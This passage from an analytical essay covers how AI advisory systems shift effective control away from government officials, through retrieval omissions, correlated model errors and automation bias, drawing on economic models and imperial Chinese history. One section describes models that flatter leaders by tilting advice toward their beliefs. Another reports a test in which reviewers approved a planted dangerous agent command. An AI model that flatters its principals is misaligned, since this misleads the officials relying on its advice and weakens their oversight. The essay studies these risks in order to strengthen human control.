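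Suppose the official's favourite option is worth 0.9 to the principal, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to the official as her own favourite. The official's cost of effort is again quadratic. Without the AI, she investigates fully and the principal gets 0.90. If the AI finds the best option 80% of the time and makes the final decision, the official's chance of learning the facts falls to 20% and the principal gets 0.84. If the official makes the final decision instead, her chance is 60% and the principal gets 0.86. The principal should therefore leave the decision to the official, but would do better without the AI. If the AI finds the best option 95% of the time, the principal gets 0.95 when the AI decides and 0.92 when the official does.

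In these examples the principal has a reason to give the AI formal authority once it is good enough. When it is not, Athey and colleagues show that she may prefer a system that is less reliable than the technology allows, or one whose choices the official dislikes, because the official will then work harder to find an alternative. This could make sense for a firm that bears the consequences of its own mistakes, but a benefits agency would find it hard to justify to a claimant who had received a bad decision from a deliberately weakened system.

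Another option is to pay people to stay alert, but this becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. If checking a file takes effort that an official values at £10, and she earns a bonus only when she finds an error, the bonus must be at least £100 when one file in ten contains an error and at least £10,000 when one in a thousand does. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches the same general conclusion. It suggests using systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Experiments would have to test whether people check more carefully under such arrangements.

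### More than one adviser

The minister can also weaken an adviser by consulting a second one, much as George III weakened his ministers by having a second set to turn to. If the contractor's system proposes 80 houses, a rival that gains from having its own draft chosen could propose 70, and the first could reply with 60. Romer and Rosenthal likewise expect open competition between proposals to produce the result the median voter wants.

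The benefit of a second adviser depends on how the advisers' aims differ. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. They find that she always gains from adding a second expert biased in the opposite direction to the first, and never from adding one biased in the same direction. If both systems favour more houses, the second has no reason to correct the first for overstating the housing shortage.

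*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. It shows that competition among AI systems with many different biases can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would, if some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to hers. One example is a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a particular company's drugs.

Suppose drugs A, B and C would give a patient benefits of 6, 8 and 7, and each company's system adds 3 points to its own drug. The systems for A and C each recommend the wrong drug. But the average scores are 7, 9 and 8, which rank the drugs correctly because the biases cancel out. Now suppose physiotherapy would give a benefit of 8.5. No company sells it, so its average score stays at 8.5, below drug B's 9. A bias that all the advisers share does not cancel out, and in this example no mix of their goals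 matches the doctor's.

In one version of the theorem, the doctor tests all the systems and uses only the one that serves her best, instead of calculating an average. The companies then have to compete to be chosen. She must be able to judge how well each system serves her, which may be difficult for a department that has lost its own planners.

Advisers with good aims can also make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

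Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern when they asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

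n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

By this measure, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The researchers also took five smaller models with freely available weights and prompted each in two ways, which made ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Suppose the minister consults two systems that each make the wrong yes-or-no recommendation in 8 cases out of 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in fewer than 1 case in 100. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 5. The second system would therefore disagree with the first in only about 3 of the 8 cases the first got wrong. If both worked from the same incomplete summary, the second might disagree in even fewer of those cases.

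Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the leading models were weakly correlated with those of the smaller ones, at about 0.07 on average. Adding the five smaller models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of that mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. If a weaker adviser's errors are largely unrelated to those of stronger advisers, it may therefore be more useful for choosing which files a person should read than for outvoting the stronger advisers. An experienced planner who works from the original papers could serve the same purpose.

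### Where the models are too simple

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal either learns everything or learns nothing, and she knows which. A minister who has read a clear four-paragraph summary may believe she has learned the facts when she has learned only what the system selected. She would then count the decision as her own, although the system had largely made it. The principal in the model also knows how closely her adviser's aims match her own, which a minister would find hard to judge after a software update.

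Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left out uncertainty and repeated votes. A minister whose department decides forty appeals a week could reject a draft for 80 houses that she slightly preferred to the fallback, in order to get better drafts later. That would give her more power than the model suggests. The drafts might then change before they reached her, so counting her refusals would understate her influence.

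Both models also assume that the decision-maker's aims stay fixed, so the minister wants 50 houses however many drafts she reads. But if she sees drafts for 80 houses every week for several years, she may come to regard 80 as normal. In the second model she would then be getting what she wanted, so a right to amend the drafts would change nothing.

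## Power over the file: selecting, summarising and drafting

Economic models treat the adviser as one party who has information or makes a proposal. An AI advisory system works in several steps, and the minister normally sees only the last. In the flood-plain appeal, the system could drop the engineers' warning at any step before the draft reached her.

### From the question to the approval screen

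First, somebody has to turn the appeal into a query that the system can search with. The contractor may have written one standard query to use for every appeal: "Does the proposal meet local housing need and comply with the district plan?" That query does not mention flooding. The minister could ask for a better one, but only if she knew the standard query existed.

The system then searches the file. Suppose the file contains 600 passages. A common method converts the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the system calculates

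a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. It keeps the passages with the highest scores, say the top 20.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, the first for housing and the second for flooding. The query is (1, 0). A passage about the housing waiting list is (4, 3) and scores 4/5, or 0.8. The engineers' warning is (5, 12) and scores 5/13, or about 0.38. If 20 other passages score higher than 0.38, the model that writes the summary never receives the warning, although nobody decided to withhold it.

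Current models can read a file of this size in full, and many systems search several times with different queries, so this omission is avoidable. Selection is still necessary when the evidence includes thousands of earlier decisions or the whole web. The result also depends on which sources are available. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (freesystems) reports that news organisations that scrutinise political claims increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while some campaign websites stay open.

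Next, the system condenses the 20 passages into four paragraphs. If each statement links to its source, the minister can check whether the source supports it. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) points out that a chatbot may not have generated its answer from the source it names, but that people can still check the source if somebody sets aside the resources. With six minutes for each file, the minister can check one or two statements. She cannot find a missing warning this way, because a passage left out of the summary has no link.

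The system then sets out the options, perhaps approval with a drainage requirement and approval without one. It leaves out a smaller development and a delay for a new flood survey. The minister can propose either, but somebody would have to work out what it involved before she could compare it with the listed options.

Once she has a draft letter, softening a sentence takes seconds, but changing an approval to a refusal means replacing the reasons, the policy references and the conditions, which could take a planner most of a day.

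On the approval screen, the minister can accept the draft with one click or send it back. If she sends it back without knowing what is missing, the system may run the same query, select the same 20 passages and return a better-written argument for the same result. Adding "flood risk" to the query at the start would have taken almost no effort. The people who can edit the standard query can therefore influence every appeal with less effort than the minister needs to influence one.

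### Deer, messengers and red ink

Niu argues that rulers in imperial China repeatedly kept formal authority while effective control moved to the people who selected information and prepared decisions. Niu calls this the Chancellor Trap and uses three cases to show different ways it can happen.

In the first, from 207 BC, the Qin dynasty chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to know which officials would obey him, so he presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials. Some kept silent, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted. Niu concludes that after this the emperor could no longer learn the truth from his officials, because telling it had become too dangerous.

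The second case is the Tang dynasty after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. The emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used eunuchs from the inner court as messengers. These eunuchs, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. This let them influence decisions without forging anything. A report of famine could not affect the emperor's decision on a military campaign if it arrived after he had approved it.

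In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. No single person could answer every document, so a Grand Secretariat developed to help. Its secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor could approve the proposal in red ink or write his own. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

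These accounts need some caution. The histories that Niu quotes all date from after the fall of the dynasties they describe, the Tang one from 1060 and the Ming one from 1739. They are the work of scholar-officials, who had long competed with eunuchs for influence. The quotation about Ming emperors is also exaggerated. The Wanli Emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, left many documents unanswered and refused for years to fill some government posts. From 1596 he sent palace eunuchs into the provinces to collect mining and commercial taxes, despite his officials' protests. He could therefore block his officials and, for some purposes, act without them.

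The Tang and Ming cases fit AI advisory systems well, since retrieval resembles the commissioners' control of reports and an AI draft resembles the secretaries' slip. The Qin case fits less well. Niu compares Zhao Gao's punishments with training that rewards a model for answers people like, but Zhao Gao frightened officials into contradicting the emperor, whereas a model trained this way tends to agree with its user. The formal warning at the benefits agency is a closer parallel to Zhao Gao's punishments, because caseworkers learned from it that disagreeing with a recommendation was risky.

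### Fewer recorded failures in ten democracies

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in modern data. If digital administration lets governments deal with failures internally, the public should hear about fewer of them. The study covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, using the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures of AI systems, and a United Nations index of online public services that runs from 0 to 1. Niu compares each country with itself over time, allows for a common trend, and uses the previous year's index.

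More digital administration was associated with a lower probability that the database contained any incident for that country and year. The coefficient was −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498, from 80 observations, so a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a probability about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 21 points lower to 1 point higher, so the result is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The UN publishes the index every two years, so the 80 observations contain only about 40 separate readings of it.

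A second analysis used a logit model, which estimates odds instead of probabilities. In this model, a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with odds of an incident almost half as high, and the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. But the model can use only countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which left six countries and 48 observations.

The third result Niu reports is that digital administration did not predict the rate of incidents once an incident had become public. But the table lists all 80 observations for this model, so the model seems to include years without any incident. If it does, it cannot show what happens after a failure becomes public.

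Even a precise estimate would not show whether these governments had fewer AI failures or whether fewer of their failures became public. Suppose a country has ten AI failures a year and the public learns of two. If better administration halves the number of failures, and the same share becomes public, the public will learn of one. If there are still ten failures but officials settle more complaints privately, so that only 10% become public, the public will also learn of one, and the database will look the same. Niu accepts this and presents the study as a test of whether the idea is plausible.

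Two scandals show that quiet failure is possible. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for risk of fraud, with dual nationality as one of the factors, and officials pursued many innocent families. Both countries scored highly for digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before the public understood it. But both cases did become public, so they cannot show how common quiet failures are. Somebody would need to measure that by counting errors without relying on complaints or journalists, for example by having independent staff redecide a random sample of old cases from the original papers.

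### A record of what the system left out

Niu proposes four remedies. The most distinctive is a record of exclusions, which the paper calls "negative provenance". For each important decision, the system would save three lists: the passages it gave the model, the passages it found but ranked too low, and the passages it cut for length. Each excluded item would have a short description and a reason, such as "redundant" or "too old". The department would also keep the query and the version of the document index, so an auditor could reconstruct the selection without seeing inside the supplier's model.

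If each search found 100 passages and kept 20, forty appeals a week would produce 3,200 exclusions, more than any minister would read. An auditor could still look for patterns, such as flood reports that the system dropped in nine out of ten flood-plain appeals. However, the record covers only what the search found. If the engineers' warning ranked 340th out of 600, it would not be on any of the three lists. To catch such omissions, the department could ask a planner to mark the essential documents in some old files, then count how many reach the summary.

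Another remedy is to slow down important approvals by requiring the official to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason before signing. The benefits agency required paperwork only for overrides, and this remedy would shift some of it to approvals. Ten extra minutes on each of forty appeals would take nearly seven hours, so the department would have to choose which appeals warranted the extra time. Niu doubts that competing companies would slow themselves down voluntarily and suggests that governments write such delays into their purchasing rules and regulations.

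The paper also recommends separating the people who improve a system's scores from those who decide whether it is safe to release. Niu's example is an American health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their medical need. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the error remained largely hidden until outside researchers examined the algorithm. A planning contractor could have a similar problem if the department paid it by the share of its drafts that ministers approved, because it would gain by writing drafts that were easy to accept.

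Finally, Niu would attach a written case against each recommendation and require the official to record how they resolved the disagreement. The critic writing that case needs its own access to the file, because the same system working from the same 20 passages could argue against the houses without mentioning the flood.

### What governments were using by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in bringing AI into its highest offices. On 2 September 2026, its Cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, 32 specialised AI advisers will assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject and make recommendations using "an approved set of inputs and sources". The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI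 curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions and present a final recommendation on each subject.

The system will also follow up decisions and their implementation. The same adviser would then prepare proposals and report on whether they worked, a combination that Fama and Jensen warn against. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. That could mean anything from formatting documents to drafting the decisions themselves.

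The Cabinet's approval and the intended functions are on the public record. Neither account identifies who approves the sources or gives figures on how often ministers follow the recommendations. The promised "faster and more accurate decisions" have not yet been demonstrated.

Evidence of actual use is better in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس أول اجتماع لـ"تنفيذي أبوظبي* (2026) reports that the emirate's Executive Council held its first meeting with an AI assistant in September 2026. Before a meeting, the platform analyses proposals and summarises every agenda item. During the meeting it supplies further summaries, questions and suggested recommendations, and afterwards it prepares the minutes and a list of actions. At the September meeting the Council's chairman, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled, approved plans to expand a nursery programme from 3,000 to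 12,000 places by 2029.

The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the AI tools "shaped discussion", but neither newspaper gives an example of a decision that changed because of them. The platform is supposed to link its outputs to the original documents. Members could use those links to catch a false statement, but they would need something like Niu's record of exclusions to notice an omission. Because the platform also writes the minutes, anyone who later asks why the Council made a decision will depend partly on the same system that prepared the discussion.

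Other Emirati plans are still targets. The government wants to deploy agentic AI, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, across half of its sectors and operations within two years (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). In November 2026 it announced 17 partners for FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run AI agents. The partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

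*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI could make US federal agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration removes regulations. An agency that makes or repeals a rule normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons. If an AI system sorted the comments and drafted the reasons, officials might have to defend a selection of evidence they had not made. These concerns do not establish how much of any rule an AI system has written.

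Some officials no longer expect a person to check everything. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government lacked the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he thought AI agents should have minimal privileges, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it has strong risk management and has analysed its networks. He also wanted continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human involvement at the same event.

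Rojas was giving his opinion about IT work, so his remark is not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers. But it suggests another way for human checking to disappear. In the planning example, the department let its planners go because the AI drafts were good. Rojas described staff cuts that came first and left too few people to check what the tools produced, whatever its quality.

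### Advice that repeats the leader's view

An adviser can also fail by telling a leader what she already thinks. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Niu explains one reason for this risk. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

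*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that cares about both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who do not realise this mistake its agreement for evidence. Users who realise it can correct for the political slant, but they still learn less because the adviser's messages depend less on the facts.

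Suppose the minister hopes that a site's flood risk is 10%, and the system reports a figure halfway between her hope and its real estimate. If its estimate is 50%, it reports 30%, and a trusting minister believes that figure. A minister who suspects the adjustment can work backwards to 50%, but doing so doubles any imprecision in the report. If the report is accurate to within 5 points, she can only narrow the estimate to between 40% and 60%.

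A department could test for flattery by submitting the same file twice, once with a note that the minister favours approval and once with a note that she favours refusal. If the recommendation changes with the note, it depends more on her opinion than on the evidence. Leaving her opinion out of the query would help, but a system that draws on her past decisions could still infer it. The UAE plans to connect new topics with earlier Cabinet decisions, which could make advice more consistent but also more likely to reflect what ministers already prefer.

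Systems can also defer to political claims without favouring any particular user. According to freesystems, models designed to avoid accusations of bias now often repeat such claims instead of evaluating them.

A flattered minister still controls her decisions, since the outcome follows her judgement and she could refuse a draft. But she has lost a check on her own mistakes, and she may not notice because she thinks an independent adviser has agreed with her.

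### Who sets up the system

A contractor that writes the query, chooses the sources and sets the number of passages to keep gains influence over every appeal, even if it wants no particular result. An engineer might choose 20 passages because more would slow the system down, and nobody might ever ask how that limit affects flood warnings. The minister would then have lost control without anybody deliberately gaining it. Faisal describes FedAI as running inside secure government infrastructure, which should give suppliers less access to confidential papers but would not by itself determine who sets the ranking rules.

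The head of government's staff could also configure the departments' systems, for example by instructing them all to judge proposals against the government's housing target. The planning minister would then have less control over her own appeals, and the centre would have more. The leader may gain from this, but the staff may too, if the leader does not know what instructions they have given. The Tang commissioners also gained power from a task the emperor gave them for his own convenience.

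Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. A president cannot supervise every official, and officials can object or delay. A president whose instructions shaped every AI-written draft would depend less on those officials. British monarchs lost control partly because they could not govern without ministers. AI could reverse this for some leaders, giving them more effective control at the expense of ministers, civil servants and perhaps legislators.

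This would worry anyone who wants more than one person to hold power. When a journalist asked how to tell whether a president using AI was still in control, Bryson replied that powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account, and that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". A system that gave nobody else a say could pass a test based only on whether the president decides.

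The planning minister could start with a log that records every change to the system's instructions, sources and settings, and who made it. Before a change took effect, the department could run last month's appeals through the old and new versions. If six recommendations differed, she could read those six files and decide whether she wanted the change.

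## What people do with machine recommendations

A change log can show the planning minister how her system has changed, but not how much notice she and her officials take of its recommendations. Researchers have measured this in child protection offices, police stations, hospitals and software teams. Staff in some of these places accept nearly every recommendation, while staff in others look at the machine's output and carry on as before.

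### Field records of acceptance and departure

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave some teams, chosen at random, a tool that uses 460 items of data to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. At the time of the study, a score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance. Teams with the tool discussed each report before looking at the score and making their final decision.

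Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some of which the teams handled without the scoring tool. They found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to close the report but took it further after seeing a score of 16 or 20. Across the reports, the scores had no statistically significant relationship with the decisions. The tool was new and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so the result may not hold once the tool is routine and nobody is recording.

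In a larger county in the western United States, the software could display a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accidental difference to compare decisions across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Teams that could see the score were less likely to investigate low-risk reports, but no more likely to investigate high-risk ones. The effect was small and faded after the first months. Morning and afternoon teams handled slightly different kinds of report, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomised trial.

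Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. A caseworker entered answers to a questionnaire, the software added up the points, and the caseworker could change the result but had to give a reason. Staff changed fewer than 4% of results. Yet GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of staff said in an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their daily work. Many saw the computer as "an ultimate decision maker", while others adjusted the profile to suit the individual.

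Some caseworkers got the result they wanted by choosing which answers to enter. These cases would appear in the record as accepted recommendations, although the caseworkers had decided them. The record also didn't show the ministry's influence. Without telling parliament or the public, officials had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. Caseworkers who accepted every result helped carry out that division of the budget, even if they didn't know about it.

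Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule a score when the evidence requires it. About 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% with a "low" one later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two scores. These are serious failures of prediction, but it is unclear whether officers deferred too much, because nobody knows how many of the 55 an unaided officer would have rated higher.

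Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, also gives an acceptance rate of 95% and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. According to a passage from the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. A press report in the same database says Spain's interior ministry objected that the audit relied on only 31 interviews, when there had been more than five million assessments. This objection somewhat weakens the finding about overwork, but it hardly affects the acceptance rate, which Spanish officials have given themselves. The ministry had also refused the auditors access to its data.

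In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. According to an official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the staff who validate the results agree with the algorithm in 95% of cases "if not more". However, the algorithm calculates its results from up to 43 risk factors that staff rate after interviewing the inmate, so some of the agreement is between staff and their own earlier judgements.

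Agreeing with the machine may also be sensible. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted reoffending more accurately with help from a machine-learning version of the tool.

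The American and European offices differed in country, task and tool, so no single cause can explain the gap between them, but one difference in procedure probably mattered. In Poland and Spain, the software produced a category that stood unless somebody changed it. In Colorado, it produced a number after the discussion was over, and the team could ignore that number without any effort because they still had to choose between investigating and closing the report.

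### Accepting a wrong answer

Field records rarely show whether a recommendation was right. Experimenters can control whether it is, and many have done so to study automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises the older research on people and distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A minister who signs an approval because the summary left out a flood warning makes an error of omission.

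Shaw and Nave's recent paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5p, not 10p. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

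People solving puzzles without a chatbot got about 46% right. Those with access to one got 71% right when it gave right answers and about 31% when it gave wrong answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who opened the chat in the first experiment followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny.

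The participants chose whether to open the chat, so the 80% figure covers only people who had already decided to ask for help. They were also solving short puzzles with little at stake. Chatbots usually get such puzzles right, so it was reasonable to trust this one, although the researchers had arranged for it to give wrong answers. But the minister would be in the same position if her system gave good advice for years and then gave bad advice about flood plains.

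A test of a programming tool found that people become less careful as they review more requests. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, and the researchers replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support a feature that replaces most of these approvals. The decline during the session is still hard to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

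Experts working in their own field seem to resist machine recommendations better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In only 67 of 560 assisted estimates did they change their answer on whether the share was above 25% to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all the estimates, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate among cases where it could have misled the expert must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

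*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, found the same contrast. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the studies with strong effects used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result, or experts doing something unfamiliar. The minister falls between these groups. She cares about the outcome and will have to defend it, but she is not a planner, and with forty files to decide in an afternoon, she has about as much time for each decision as an online worker.

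The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. The benefits agency's override form likewise made corrections extra work for its caseworkers.

### Accepting the advice that fits

A person can accept most of a machine's recommendations without being influenced by them. Suppose a caseworker reads 100 files, forms a view on each, and finds that the system agrees with her on 90. If she accepts those 90 recommendations and rejects the other 10, her acceptance rate is 90%, but every outcome is the same as it would have been without the system. Researchers use the terms selective adherence and selective acceptance for following advice because it matches what one already believes. Automation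 bias would lead her to accept the other 10 recommendations as well.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both ideas in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants read about a decision and received a prediction that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither greater deference to the algorithm nor a greater tendency to follow stereotypical advice. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible, but a single experiment cannot confirm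 it.

The Douglas County transcripts contain a milder version of selective acceptance. When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers said it "makes sense" and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. When the score did not match, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool, arguing that it gave too much weight to a family's history or could not take into account that a counsellor was already helping the parents.

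Some of these objections were correct, because the tool did not use the current report and its score could not reflect an injury the child had just suffered. Others were mistaken, because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use them. The objections, sound or not, came up only when the score was unwelcome, so nobody would have looked for a danger that both the tool and the team had missed.

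Automation bias threatens control by making the outcome depend on the system rather than the official. In selective acceptance, the official still decides, but she mistakes the system's agreement with her for an independent check. A warning not to trust the machine too much might reduce automation bias, but could make selective acceptance worse by giving her another reason to dismiss scores she dislikes.

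### When overriding makes decisions worse

Officials who ignore good advice can also do harm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who, more or less by chance, received similar defendants but released different shares of them. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic details.

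Haim and Vaithianathan reach a similar conclusion about child protection. The staff's decisions did not predict which children the authorities would remove from home over the next two years, and they calculate that a policy based on the scores would have done better. Their result warrants some caution because the tool predicts removal, while the law requires staff to decide whether the present allegation justifies an investigation. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that helped develop the Douglas County tool.

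Doctors have underused good advice as well. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not diagnose cases significantly better than doctors with conventional resources (median scores of 76% and 74%). GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, so many of the doctors with access must have failed to ask for its answer or to use it.

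Whether an override is a mistake depends on the purpose of the decision. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores for people convicted of non-violent felonies. The scores affected sentences, but judges appeared to use them less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges gave shorter sentences to young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This was an error if the only aim was to reduce reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who overrides a score for that reason is weighing blame, which the score does not measure.

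People and algorithms can also do better together than the override record suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in a similar child protection office, where access to a risk tool made interventions more accurate and reduced hospital-reported injuries.

An override rate is a poor measure of quality. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 5 are wrong.

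| What the official does | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Overrides the 5 that are wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 5 at random | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average | 9.5 on average |
| Overrides 20, including 4 of the wrong ones | 4 | 16 | 17 |

The second and third officials override the system at the same rate, but one makes no errors while the other makes nearly twice as many as the system. The fourth catches most of the system's mistakes but still does the most damage. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding improves decisions only when more than half of the overrides are right.

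One of the two kinds of error is often worse than the other. Suppose that failing to protect a woman in danger is 20 times as bad as protecting one who turns out to be safe. A Spanish police officer should then raise a low score whenever she thinks the chance of danger is above 1 in 21. She would be right to do this even in cases close to that limit, where about 20 out of 21 of her overrides would look unnecessary afterwards.

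Control also does not require accuracy, since even the bail judges who did no better than chance were making their own decisions. A government that wants both has to find out which of its officials improve on the machine's recommendations, and in which cases.

### Skills that fade without practice

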